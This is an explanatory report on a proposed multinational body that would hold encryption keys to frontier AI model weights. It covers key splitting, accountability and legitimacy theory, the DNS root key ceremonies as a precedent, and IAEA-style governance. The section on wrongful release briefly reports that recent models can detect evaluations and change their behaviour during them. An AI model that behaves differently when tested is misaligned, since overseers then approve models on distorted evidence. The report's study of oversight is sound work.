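# Accountability and legitimacy of a multinational authority over AI model keys

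## What would a multinational key authority do, and what would make it accountable and legitimate?

A multinational key authority is a proposed international body that would control the keys to the most powerful AI models. Developers would store these models in encrypted form, and nobody could run or share one without the approval of the authority, which would act for a group of states. The idea comes from a small literature, mostly published since 2024, on how rival governments could limit dangerous AI without having to trust each other. That literature covers who would hold the keys, and whom they would answer to, in much less depth than whether the technical controls would work.

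### Weights, encryption and key shares

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a readable copy and enough computing power can run the model, duplicate it, or retrain it to remove its developer's safeguards. Encryption makes the file unreadable without a key, which is a much shorter number, so a thief who takes only the encrypted file cannot use the model. Whoever controls the key therefore controls the model, as long as no readable copy exists elsewhere.

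That condition is hard to meet, because a chip needs the weights in readable form to run a model. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a hardware solution. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would encrypt the weights before they left the device and could, if needed, allow only certain other devices to decrypt them. Forcing the enclosure open would wipe the secrets inside. A software technique with a similar name provides weaker protection. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a version in which the owner finds a small set of especially sensitive weights and alters them until the model is useless. The key is a list of their positions and correct values. Anyone who unlocks the model then has the ordinary weights, and the key holder can no longer control their use.

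Cryptographers can also split a key into n shares, each useless alone, and give them to different people or governments. Any k of the shares are then enough to use the key. This arrangement already backs up the key that secures the Internet's domain names. A related method keeps the key whole, but the chip accepts an instruction only when enough parties have signed it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the hardware proposal, includes a sketch of the code for this method, which is meant to stop any single party from imposing excessive restrictions on everyone else's chips.

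### What the authority would decide

A developer with a finished model would apply for release, meaning permission to decrypt the weights, run them or hand them over. The authority could refuse or agree with conditions. Petrie and colleagues describe an intermediate option called controlled deployment, in which a model runs only on approved chips, with its safeguards in place, and users cannot extract the weights. The authority could later suspend a release if the chips need to renew their permission periodically. It could also destroy a model by having the key holders erase enough shares to make the encrypted file permanently unreadable, provided no readable copy survives.

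These powers differ in how reversible they are. Destroying the key is permanent, and handing over readable weights is effectively permanent because the recipient can copy them. The authority can reverse a refusal or a suspension the next day, although people who depended on the model may have suffered in the meantime.

The authority's power depends on how often others need its approval. If developers turn to it only for recovery, such as after losing their own key, models run without it and a slow or divided authority does little daily harm. The main danger is then that key holders might secretly combine their shares. If chips need its permission for every use, or a licence that expires every few months, the authority could cut off every firm, hospital and ministry that relies on the model simply by not acting. Petrie and colleagues point out that withholding a renewal is the only reliable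 way to build a remote off-switch, because a chip's owner could block any signal telling it to stop. A deadlocked vote on the day a licence expires would therefore have the same effect as a unanimous refusal.

### What the existing proposals specify

The proposal closest to a key authority is probably "model locking", part of the plan for a global "Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025). Most of that plan concerns controlling chips to stop large training runs before they happen. Model locking covers the models produced by runs that go ahead. Chips would encrypt the weights during training, and any part of the model that left a chip would be encrypted. Researchers could still train and test the model, but to deploy it elsewhere or transfer it, they would need a decryption key from an oversight body, which would first assess the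 risks. Governments would have to require large or high-risk training runs to use chips with the lock built in, and auditors would visit training sites to check that these chips were being used.

Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in the scheme. The lock does not stop the laboratory that trained the model from misusing it on its own premises, so they treat it as a way to delay or gate deployment and want other controls alongside it. The lock is also not ready to build, and they estimate that the remaining research will take one to five years. They take this figure from Scher and Thiergart (2024), who warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the vast majority of the verification approaches they survey still need years of work.

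The proposal gives little detail about the institution itself. It leaves open whether the oversight body would be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a consortium of safety evaluators. This choice matters a great deal because a national regulator answers to one government and a treaty organisation to its members, while a consortium of evaluators might answer only to its funders. The proposal includes joint control by several parties as a feature of "more advanced" schemes, but does not specify which parties or how they would vote.

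In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (April 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Multiparty control of training runs, where a run starts only once every required party has signed, was rated "speculative". It resembles the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, and no prototype exists. Ansari lists the open questions: how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not respond, how much delay the signatures would add, and how to select the signatories. The rating concerns permission to start training, so it doesn't transfer exactly to permission to release weights, but a release scheme would face all the same institutional questions.

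Ansari thinks the main objection to a related power, disabling chips remotely, is political. Concentrating that power creates a single point of leverage that many states would find unacceptable, and nobody has yet designed in detail a way to spread it among several jurisdictions. Ansari also cites an estimate that on-chip metering, one of the features a treaty would most need, would take 18 months to four years to develop, followed by four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. This delay would give governments that wanted a key authority several years to debate its constitution before it had much to control.

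### Who would answer, to whom, for what, and with what consequence?

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, the political scientists Grant and Keohane (2005) define accountability as the right of some actors to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. A key authority raises a difficulty with each of the definition's four parts.

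Grant and Keohane say one advantage of delegating power to officeholders is that everyone knows whom to blame. Splitting a key makes this harder to know. If seven governments hold shares and five must act to use the key, at least five take part in a bad release. A bad refusal may involve only three, and each can say that the others could have given way. Unless the authority records what each key holder did and why, nobody in particular is responsible.

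Grant and Keohane describe two rival models of whom an authority should answer to. Under the delegation model, power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power. Under the participation model, they answer to those affected by their decisions. Elections in a democratic state serve both purposes, but internationally, an institution can answer to one group without answering to the other, as in their example of the World Bank. The Bank's weighted votes give the major financial powers control of its board, and its officials lose their jobs if they antagonise the US government badly enough. This makes the Bank accountable under the delegation model, but the poor, whom it also speaks of empowering, have no comparable hold over it. A key authority would start with the same split, since the states able to create it are a small part of the world that its decisions would affect.

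What a key holder is accountable for depends on whether it is an agent or a trustee. An agent is supposed to follow the wishes of whoever appointed it. A trustee has duties attached to the office and may have to defy the appointing government to carry them out, as judges sometimes do. If a government told its key holder to withhold a share because the applicant was a commercial rival, obeying would be proper for an agent but an abuse of office for a trustee. A treaty would have to specify which role key holders have, and none of the technical proposals discusses this.

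Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms that impose consequences in world politics. Superiors discipline subordinates, states supervise the organisations they set up, funders cut budgets, courts apply the law, investors and customers take their money elsewhere, peers stop cooperating, and a bad public reputation causes harm of its own. Most of these could apply to a key authority. Market pressure would have little or no effect, because a developer whose application failed would have no other authority to turn to. Grant and Keohane also found that multilateral organisations are, on the whole, more accountable than powerful states. Critics of these organisations are really objecting to whom they answer to, which is mainly those same powerful states.

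They also distinguish checks and balances, which require several actors to cooperate before anything can happen, from accountability, which means exposing, judging and punishing what someone has already done. A rule that five of seven key holders must act is a check. It gives nobody the right to an explanation and sets no penalty for key holders who get it wrong. This is a weakness in technical proposals that rely on multiparty approval to prevent abuse, because they leave accountability to others. A check is worth more for the authority's irreversible acts, since dismissing the key holders does not bring the weights back. Accountability is more useful for refusals and suspensions, which can still be corrected.

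### The right to rule and the belief in it

Legitimacy is a separate matter. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of it. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule. This means that its officials are morally justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience, and that those subject to the rules have reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right.

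A key authority could be widely seen as legitimate while a few members quietly steered its decisions. It could also decide fairly and still be widely seen as illegitimate in the states it refused. To survive, it would need its members to see it as legitimate. Petrie and colleagues concede that any state able to make chips could gradually leave such an agreement by producing chips without the lock, so chip-making members in particular must continue to see the authority as legitimate. Opinion surveys and ratification counts measure only this perception, not whether the authority deserves it.

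Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent states give by signing a treaty is not enough to give an international institution the right to rule. Many governments do not legitimately represent their own people and so have no legitimacy to pass on. Weak states often sign because staying out would hurt them too much, so their consent is not fully voluntary. Buchanan and Keohane have the World Trade Organization in mind, and a body that controlled access to frontier AI would put at least as much pressure on weak states to join. Even in democracies, so many steps separate voters from international officials that the popular will barely affects what those officials do. Requiring every state's consent would also let tyrannies veto an institution's legitimacy. Nor is there a world democracy that could authorise the key authority directly.

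They propose three tests instead, and an institution's claim grows stronger the more of them it passes and the better it does so.

The first is minimal moral acceptability, which means the institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. If a government used a model to hunt down a minority, a key authority that kept renewing the government's licence for that model would probably fail this standard.

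An institution passes the second test, comparative benefit, if it provides something that no feasible alternative would provide better. Whether a key authority would pass is disputed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that no organisation controls the whole chain from model to chips to application, and favours several partly independent centres, each with its own means of control and each monitoring the others. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise recommends layers of safeguards over reliance on any single point of control. If these papers are right, a single authority fails the test however fair its procedures. The best reply is that a leaked model cannot be recalled, so a system of several independent centres is only as safe as its most careless centre.

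The third test, institutional integrity, compares what an institution does with what it claims to do. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone showing that, in the 1990s, the International Monetary Fund enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons. They also cite the United Nations' Oil-for-Food programme, which granted permissions, as a key authority would. The programme let Iraq sell $64.2 billion of oil under supervision, and more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. A key authority would fail this test if it claimed to base its decisions on safety but based them on alliances.

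Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution passes these tests, so Buchanan and Keohane also require openness. The institution must publicly justify its important decisions and release enough information for outsiders to challenge them. Outsiders must also be able to dispute the terms of accountability, including who is entitled to judge. An institution that persistently stonewalls is presumed illegitimate. This standard would be awkward for a key authority, because its best evidence for refusing a model might be a working demonstration of how to misuse it, which could be dangerous to publish.

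### The audiences and their quarrels

At least five groups would judge the authority, and they would not want the same things from it.

| Audience | What it would want | What it would fear |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier states, chiefly the United States and China | Secrecy for their models and power to block decisions that threaten their security | A rival inspecting their models or switching them off |
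| Non-frontier states | Access to models, a real vote, reasons for refusals | A cartel that keeps the technology for itself |
| Developers | Quick, predictable rulings and protection for trade secrets | Delay, leaks and favours to competitors |
| Users | Service that does not stop | Suspension of a model they have come to rely on |
| The public | Protection from dangerous releases | Harm from a decision in which it had no part |

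The sharpest disagreement is over access to the models. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), expects that states in a joint AI project may want the trained weights themselves, and suggests secure transfer to licensed companies or agencies in each country. There is a moral argument for sharing the benefits with states outside the project. Those states also have bargaining power, because misuse of AI in the Global South could threaten rich countries just as a biosafety failure there could. But a model might leak from any additional place where it runs, and frontier states would count each one as a risk.

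This reflects a disagreement about what an international AI body is for. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts clubs, whose members already shared values before cooperating on AI, with a broad coalition organised around access and development, which requires only that members be sovereign states and accepts that common standards will be weak. A key authority needs strong common standards because it has to turn people down, which favours a club, but it also claims to act for the world, which favours a broad coalition.

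Users and the public want incompatible things from the power to suspend AI work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a safeguard that would please users, in which chips could irrevocably allow certain work the authorities had approved, such as running a model they had confirmed to be safe. This would prevent a later majority from withdrawing permission for political reasons, but it would also prevent anyone from withdrawing it if the model turned out to be dangerous.

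The public is the hardest audience to define. Grant and Keohane observe that if being affected by a decision entitled people to a say in it, anyone who buys gasoline could sit in on OPEC's deliberations. Democratic governments can speak for their own citizens, but they have little reason to weigh harm to foreigners, so the best-organised democracies in the authority might work against the publics of non-frontier states.

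### Wrongful release and wrongful refusal

The authority can fail by releasing a model it should have kept locked or by withholding one it should have released. It can withhold a model by refusing to release it, suspending it, or letting a licence lapse while the members argue.

Wrongful release, the failure that most of the technical literature addresses, may be hard to recognise in advance. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that legitimate oversight depends on overseers being able to evaluate what they oversee, and notes that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour during it. Key holders could follow every procedure and still approve a model based on test results that the model had distorted.

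Wrongful refusal gets less attention, although the same engineers admit the danger. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global regime of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse", and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes that an authority issuing licences chip by chip could arbitrarily restrict particular users. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives a recent example of dependence, in which a US licence requirement that year cut off foreign access to an American company's frontier models. A letter of 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for the more specialised model, which was otherwise available only to approved US institutions. Users abroad regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter guardrails. Washington may have had good reasons, but foreign users had no vote on them.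 A multinational authority would improve on this only if it gave those users some standing that one government's export office does not.

Guarding against wrongful releases makes wrongful refusals more likely, and vice versa. For example, requiring more key holders to agree before a release makes a reckless release less likely but lets more governments block a harmless one. An authority that waited for complaints would also hear mostly about its refusals. A developer or ministry that has lost access knows at once, and can identify the decision and put a figure on the damage. But the victims of a wrongful release may live in countries that never took part, and may not learn for months that a decision was made.

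## Is there a working example of a key held on behalf of the world?

The closest existing example is the key that signs the root of the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to find the numerical address behind a name such as example.org. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, has managed this key since 2010 with the help of volunteers. The key holders come from 17 countries, and a minimum number of them must take part for the key to be used. The scheme also has an outside auditor and a public record of more than 60 signing ceremonies, but it has rarely faced a political fight over whether to use the key.

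### What the key does

Anyone who can forge a DNS answer can send a bank's customers to a fake site. To prevent this, many domain owners sign their records, and resolvers (the computers that look up names for users) can check the signatures. A resolver checks the key for example.org against the key for .org, and the key for .org against the root key. ICANN guards the private half of the root key, and every resolver that checks signatures keeps the public half on file and trusts it without further proof.

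The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) is the arm of ICANN that operates the key. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows the private half to sign only the root's own short list of public keys and, to prove possession, itself. One key on the list belongs to Verisign, the American company that maintains the root's data and signs it day to day.

Signatures made with the root key may normally last no longer than 21 days, so ICANN makes a few months' worth in advance, usually four times a year. If ICANN stopped, the supply of valid signatures would run out, and resolvers that check them would begin to reject genuine answers. The root key resembles the expiring licences proposed for AI chips in this respect.

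### Who holds it

ICANN keeps copies of the private half at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site stores them in hardware security modules, sealed devices that never connect to a network and can erase the key if someone tampers with them. Three groups of seven volunteers hold items that staff need in order to use or restore the key. The countries below come from IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, the public register of these volunteers.

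| Group | What each person keeps | Threshold | What the group makes possible | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic officers, Virginia | Metal key to a deposit box at the site | 3 of 7 | Switching on a module to sign | Australia, Chile, Czechia, Sri Lanka, Sweden, United States, Zimbabwe |
| Cryptographic officers, California | Metal key to a deposit box at the site | 3 of 7 | Switching on a module to sign | Brazil, Germany, Iceland, Mauritius, Philippines, Sweden, Tanzania |
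| Recovery key shareholders | Share of the key that encrypts the backups | 5 of 7 | Restoring the root key if every module fails | China, Czechia, Denmark, New Zealand, Trinidad and Tobago, United States (two) |

The recovery threshold is probably higher because recovery shareholders keep their own shares, while the officers' smartcards stay in the deposit boxes. Five shareholders acting together would still not have the root key, because their shares only rebuild the key that encrypts the backups, and the backups remain in safes at the two sites. Each shareholder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

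The officers have less power than their title suggests. ICANN staff do the signing, while the officers unlock the cards and watch. IANA publishes the PIN for every card, 11223344, in its policy, so the protection comes from the boxes, the safes and the number of people in the room.

Staff can sign without the officers if necessary. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), if too few officers can attend, staff first look for another date or ask officers to send their metal keys by courier. If the signatures are about to expire, staff drill the deposit boxes open on camera. If neither site is usable, they may generate a temporary key elsewhere and publish its public half for resolvers to trust. The procedure has no separate rules for officers who refuse to come, so a boycott could embarrass ICANN but probably could not stop it from signing.

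The three-of-seven rule therefore protects against secret use of the key, but the operator can override it openly in an emergency. A model key authority that copied this emergency override would give its key holders no real power to block anything. Without an override, the absence of a few key holders could shut down every model whose licence was due for renewal.

ICANN also deals with absences by stockpiling signatures. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists the April 2020 session, held early in the pandemic, as covering three quarterly periods instead of one, and the next session as taking place in February 2021. IANA's policy requires both ICANN's operator and Verisign to consent to stockpiling, with approval from their executives. An AI authority could also stockpile renewals, but whoever held them could then keep a model running after the members had changed their minds.

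### How the key holders get the job

No government appoints the 21 volunteers, whom ICANN calls Trusted Community Representatives. Anyone with no direct affiliation to ICANN, its operating arm or Verisign may submit a statement of interest, and IANA fills vacancies from these applicants. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* include integrity, knowledge of the DNS and "the broadest cultural and geographic diversity" consistent with the other criteria. In 2010, when ICANN chose the first 21, IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* also barred anyone affiliated with the US Department of Commerce. The current register no longer mentions the department.

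The 21 come from many countries for such a small group, and only three are American, but the spread is uneven. China has one recovery shareholder and no officer, Russia has had nobody since its officer left in 2023, and the register lists no one from India, past or present. Five of the 12 people in the backup pool are American and three are Dutch, so future replacements could narrow the spread. In *New TCR Selection Process*, Abley (2017) recalled that the founders had feared they would not find enough African volunteers but did. He also complained that the scheme had far too few women.

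Four of the original 21 still serve, one as an officer and three as recovery shareholders. ICANN introduced term limits for officers in 2017 and phased them in to avoid a sudden turnover. Eleven of the 14 officers have started since the beginning of 2022. Officers hand over to their successors at a ceremony, as two western officers did in El Segundo in February 2025.

The obvious weakness is that ICANN chooses its own monitors. IANA's *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives* describes them as ambassadors who report back to the technical community on whether the operator is managing the key properly. That community has no formal way to dismiss a representative who reports badly or not at all. Representatives stay honest mostly to protect their reputation among other engineers, who know each other and can read the logs. Diplomats holding shares in a model key would have different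 peers and would probably also have to satisfy a minister.

### One ceremony, step by step

A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign sends IANA a file of the public keys it wants signed for the coming quarter. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that the file divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days. IANA publishes a draft script so that people watching the live broadcast and the few observers in the room can follow each action and notice any departure from the script.

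IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* covers the session of 30 April 2026 in Culpeper. The day before, staff serviced the two safes, with a separate script and camera footage for each. The main ceremony began at 1 p.m. As at every ceremony, the officers had to check the seals and serial numbers on the tamper-evident bags that held the equipment. Their cards then went into the module one at a time, and at least three officers had to stay while it was on.

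Staff ran the signing computer from a system image that IANA had published along with its digital fingerprint, so outsiders could inspect the same software. The logs record three signing runs within about ten minutes. The first continued the key change planned for October, and the other two produced signatures for backing out of it. IANA later posted the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras, the computer and module logs, and certificates showing that staff had destroyed two old modules.

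Small things go wrong fairly often. Staff record any departure from the script as an exception. An officer writing in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* reports that the April 2025 ceremony was the first without an exception in their two years of service. Another officer, in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), mentions a failed safe lock that once caused a two-day delay. Each ceremony ends with a review of the lessons learned.

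An outside firm audits the operator every year. IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions, for the period ending 30 November 2025. An "exception" here means a failure of ICANN's controls, not every slip in a script. Sixteen clean audits are good evidence that ICANN follows its own rules, but they don't show whether the rules are good, for example whether both sites should be in the same country.

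### Who watches the operator

Until 2016 the key's operator, ICANN, answered to the US Department of Commerce under a contract. *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (Ljunggren, Okubo and colleagues, 2010) set the original rules for the key to meet the department's requirements. In Grant and Keohane's terms, this was accountability by delegation, because the department could move the contract elsewhere if ICANN performed badly, a power no other government had.

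In March 2014 the department announced that it would hand this role to the "global multistakeholder community", meaning the companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments that take part in ICANN's work. It also ruled out any plan to replace the department with an intergovernmental body. Thirty people from 13 communities coordinated the work, according to ICG's *IANA stewardship transition proposal*, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016. The United States thus gave up formal control of the nearest thing to a world key but refused to pass it to a body of states, which is what a multinational key authority would be.

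A legal entity called the Empowered Community replaced the contract. It consists of five groups within ICANN, and governments are only one of them. It can reject budgets and bylaw changes and remove individual directors or the entire board, according to John Curran, the head of the North American address registry and one of the recovery shareholders, in a discussion beneath CircleID's *The Public Interest and the Root*.

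Individual complainants can also use ICANN's Independent Review Process. Anyone ICANN has materially harmed by breaking its own articles or bylaws can take the claim to a panel of outside arbitrators, and the bylaws have made the panel's decisions binding since the 2016 reforms.

The .africa case is a good example, although it concerned a domain ending and not the key. DotConnectAfrica, a Mauritius-based trust, had applied to run .africa, and the African Union backed a rival. In 2013 ICANN's committee of governments advised the board to reject the trust's application without explaining why, and the board accepted the advice without asking for reasons. The independent review panel decided in July 2015, about 21 months after the trust filed its claim, that the board had broken ICANN's rules and should let the application proceed. The application then failed for lack of support from African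 governments, and ICANN gave .africa to the rival in 2017.

This is probably the most useful case in ICANN's record for a model key authority. A group of states objected, ICANN went along with them, and outside arbitrators held that it should have looked into the objection first. But the arbitrators could judge only ICANN, not the governments behind the objection. A developer in the same position might wait almost two years for a second hearing, by which time its model would be out of date.

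### The key change of October 2026

ICANN has replaced the root key only twice, in 2018 and on 11 October 2026. The second change tested how well one operator can coordinate millions of machines it does not own. Staff generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in the root in January 2025, 21 months before it took over. A study by Duane Wessels of Verisign, cited by LACNIC, found early in that period that about 90 percent of resolvers had accepted the new key.

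The new key began signing at 14:00 UTC as planned, and ICANN's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* status page reported no signs of widespread disruption. ICANN declared the change complete on 15 October, but said it was assessing reports that some systems had been affected. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, gives 11 January 2027 as the date for revoking the old key.

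The failures that did occur were odd and local. In *ASUS missed the key*, Niiranen (2026) tested a home router whose latest firmware, from 31 August, still trusted only the old key. Reddit's main address worked, but the addresses that serve its images failed, as did two unrelated sites. The same names resolved normally through Google and Cloudflare. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found a report of older Ubuntu servers that could no longer look up signed domains, which left email undelivered. By the Tuesday morning after the change, it had found no complaints about it on the main mailing list for DNS operators.

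This is encouraging, but silence on a mailing list is weak evidence. Resolvers can keep old records for up to two days, so faults appear late, and someone whose pictures fail to load is unlikely to suspect the root key. People harmed by a refusal may likewise notice that something has stopped working without knowing that someone stopped it, or who. ICANN also had no power to make ASUS update its routers. A key authority whose chips needed new keys would depend on manufacturers and data centres in the same way, and a missed update could take a hospital's model offline.

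### A world resource under Californian law

Joanna Kulesza, the law professor who wrote the CircleID article, objects to the arrangement because everyone depends on the root, but private contracts and US non-profit law govern it. No treaty gives states or communities a right to take part, and she argues that people harmed by a decision can get only an internal review. She proposes a tribunal that can order binding remedies, and duties of fairness like those of a public body, without handing the root to governments.

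The officer who wrote for APNIC points out that the US government could restrict access to the sites and keep foreign representatives away, and suggests sites near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. The register of representatives lists none of the seven western officers under the United States, so an entry ban could leave El Segundo without its three officers. The signing would still go ahead, since staff could drill the boxes open, but without the independent witnesses whose presence is the reason for the ceremony.

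Curran replied to Kulesza that the review is not merely internal, because the Empowered Community's powers are legally enforceable, and that ICANN and its directors accept those powers as real. Curran is giving ICANN's side of the argument but does not speak for the company. Karl Auerbach, a California lawyer and former ICANN director, was not persuaded. Auerbach doubts that a non-profit can have exactly one member, and thinks an injured party would no longer know whom to sue. While on the board, Auerbach had to fight an 18-month lawsuit to inspect the company's ledgers.

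Kulesza seems to me to be right about participation and wrong about review.

Auerbach won that lawsuit in a court provided by Californian law, and the .africa trust won its arbitration, so outside review does exist. Making the root's operator a treaty body would give more states a voice. But treaty bodies normally have immunity from national courts, so individuals could have fewer remedies unless the treaty created new ones.

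### How far the comparison holds

The data that the root key signs is public, and the key only proves that the data is genuine. A thief who obtained the private half of the key could do serious harm by signing forgeries, but ICANN could generate a new key, and the stolen one would become useless as resolvers switched over. An emergency switch without 21 months of preparation would be messy, but there is no equivalent remedy for leaked model weights.

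The root's key holders also make no policy decisions. Disputes such as who should run .africa go to ICANN's board long before any ceremony, and at the ceremony the officers only confirm that staff are following the script. A model key authority could divide the work in the same way, with a council deciding on releases and key holders checking that each order was genuine before acting on it. This would guard against thieves and rogue employees, but not against a council that had given in to its strongest member.

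Almost everyone wants the root signed. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) counted 12 submissions to a public consultation on the next key change, which will also replace the type of signature, and the objections were mainly technical. A state that blocked a ceremony would break its own citizens' connections along with everyone else's, whereas it might lose nothing and gain a year's lead by blocking the release of a rival's AI model.

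Those who distrust ICANN can also stop using its root. Auerbach notes that competing roots have existed for decades and can work, and that people stay with the main one largely because ICANN and its partners run it well. A country could set its resolvers to trust a different key and still use the same public data. A non-frontier state locked out of an encrypted model has no such alternative, so a model key authority would need more formal accountability than the root's operator does.

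A model key authority could adopt much of the root's routine without exposing the weights. It could publish its scripts, film its ceremonies, release the logs, require yearly proof that each share is safe, and limit in writing what the key may do. But the root doesn't show how to handle the dangerous evidence behind a release decision, because its ceremonies involve no evidence that must be kept secret.

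The root has faced at least one openly political demand. In February 2022, days after the Russian invasion, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domain endings, including .ru. ICANN refused within days, saying it had to remain neutral. A Russian, Dmitry Burkov, was then still one of the seven officers in El Segundo. ICANN could stay neutral by carrying on as before, but an authority deciding a contested release application would favour one side by approving it and the other by refusing or delaying.

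## Who would appoint the authority's leaders, and who could remove them?

Member governments would probably appoint the leaders of an authority over AI model keys, as they do at the international agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons. The treaties that created those agencies describe how governments choose a director, but neither contains a procedure for dismissing one. In 2002 the United States persuaded the members of the chemical weapons agency to dismiss its director three years before his term ended. A tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful in 2003, but by then his successor had been in the job for about a year.

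### Three layers, and where the keys could sit

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states have destroyed their chemical weapons and are not making more. Each has an assembly of all members that normally meets once a year, a smaller council of governments that handles most business in between, and a director with a permanent staff. At the IAEA, these are the General Conference, the Board of Governors and the Director General. At the OPCW, they are the Conference of the States Parties, the Executive Council and a Director-General who heads the Technical Secretariat.

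Keys could be held at any of these layers. If every member of the assembly held a share, every non-frontier state would take part in every decision. But Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, counted 178 members of the IAEA. In an assembly of that size, requiring half the members to act would mean collecting 89 shares for each licence renewal.

A council is quicker, but its membership keeps changing. Eleven of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board come up for election every year. A key authority run this way would have to issue new key shares to incoming governments and make the old ones useless, because no inspector could prove that a departing government had kept no copy.

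The director could act within the hour, but one person is easier to threaten, bribe or replace than a council. If the director held the keys, any state able to get the director dismissed would have a way to take control of the models. It would be safer to give the director no share of the keys and leave them with separate holders, who would act on the council's orders.

### Delegates, civil servants or experts

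Those key holders could be government delegates, employees of the authority, or outside experts.

| Key holder | Who appoints and dismisses them | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| State delegate under instruction | Their own government, at any time | Everyone knows which government to blame | The government uses the share as a bargaining chip |
| International civil servant | The authority | A duty to refuse orders from any government | Dependence on governments for renewal, budget or the next job |
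| Independent expert | A selection panel or the assembly | No career in the organisation to protect | Ties to AI developers, and nobody with a clear right to dismiss them |

Powerful states would find delegates easiest to accept, because each state could be sure that its delegate would use its share as the state wished. Delegates are a poor choice for routine renewals, because a state could tell its delegate to withhold the share from a commercial rival, and the delegate would have no grounds to refuse.

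International civil servants have grounds to refuse outside instructions. The IAEA's Statute forbids the Director General and staff to seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the agency, and its members promise not to try to influence them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. How much such a rule would protect a key holder depends on what happens to those who refuse instructions.

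Experts, like ICANN's Trusted Community Representatives, have the weakest formal ties to governments. But an expert who goes home after each meeting is subject to one country's laws, and its police could demand the expert's key share unless the treaty granted immunity. Many people who understand frontier models well enough to judge a release have worked for one of the few companies that build them.

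The United States has already opposed the United Nations' appointment of AI experts with far less power than the authority's leaders would have. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, to appoint 40 people to a scientific panel on AI from a list drawn up by the Secretary-General. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. If the United States would not accept this procedure for choosing people who only write reports, it is unlikely to accept it for choosing people who could lock American models.

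A mixture of officials is therefore more plausible than any one kind. Civil servants could handle renewals under rules set in advance, but frontier states would probably insist that delegates decide on the first release of a powerful model, because that release may be irreversible.

### How the IAEA fills its Board

Fyhr (2024), in *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development*, calls the Board of Governors the IAEA's most important policy body. Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced member. In practice, this fills 13 seats.

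The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years. Latin America gets five of these seats, Western Europe four, Africa four, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia region two, the South East Asia and Pacific region one, and the Far East one. The last two seats rotate among regions. An elected member cannot immediately stand again for the same kind of seat. The Board decides most questions by simple majority, with one vote per government.

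The Statute does not define "most advanced". The sitting Board decides, so its designated members help to judge whether they themselves still qualify.

This arrangement was controversial from the start. In *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), Mayhew traces it to an American draft of 1955, which proposed 16 seats, ten of them reserved for leading nuclear states and suppliers of nuclear material. Israel complained that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". Burma warned of a monopoly, and Egypt wanted states that claimed nuclear superiority to prove it. India's delegate predicted that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create a new colonial situation. Belgium, then a major source of uranium, replied that there would be no agency without the producers and that they were entitled to seats.

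Twelve countries agreed in 1956 that the IAEA's Board of Governors would have 23 seats, and the 86 states that met later that year to adopt the Statute were reluctant to renegotiate. Members have since enlarged the Board, but Mayhew's history shows that changes depended heavily on who wanted them. A 1984 amendment that made room for China among the designated members took effect in 1990. A 1999 amendment that would add elected seats and expand the Board to 43 is still not in force. Some member states belong to no region and so cannot stand for election.

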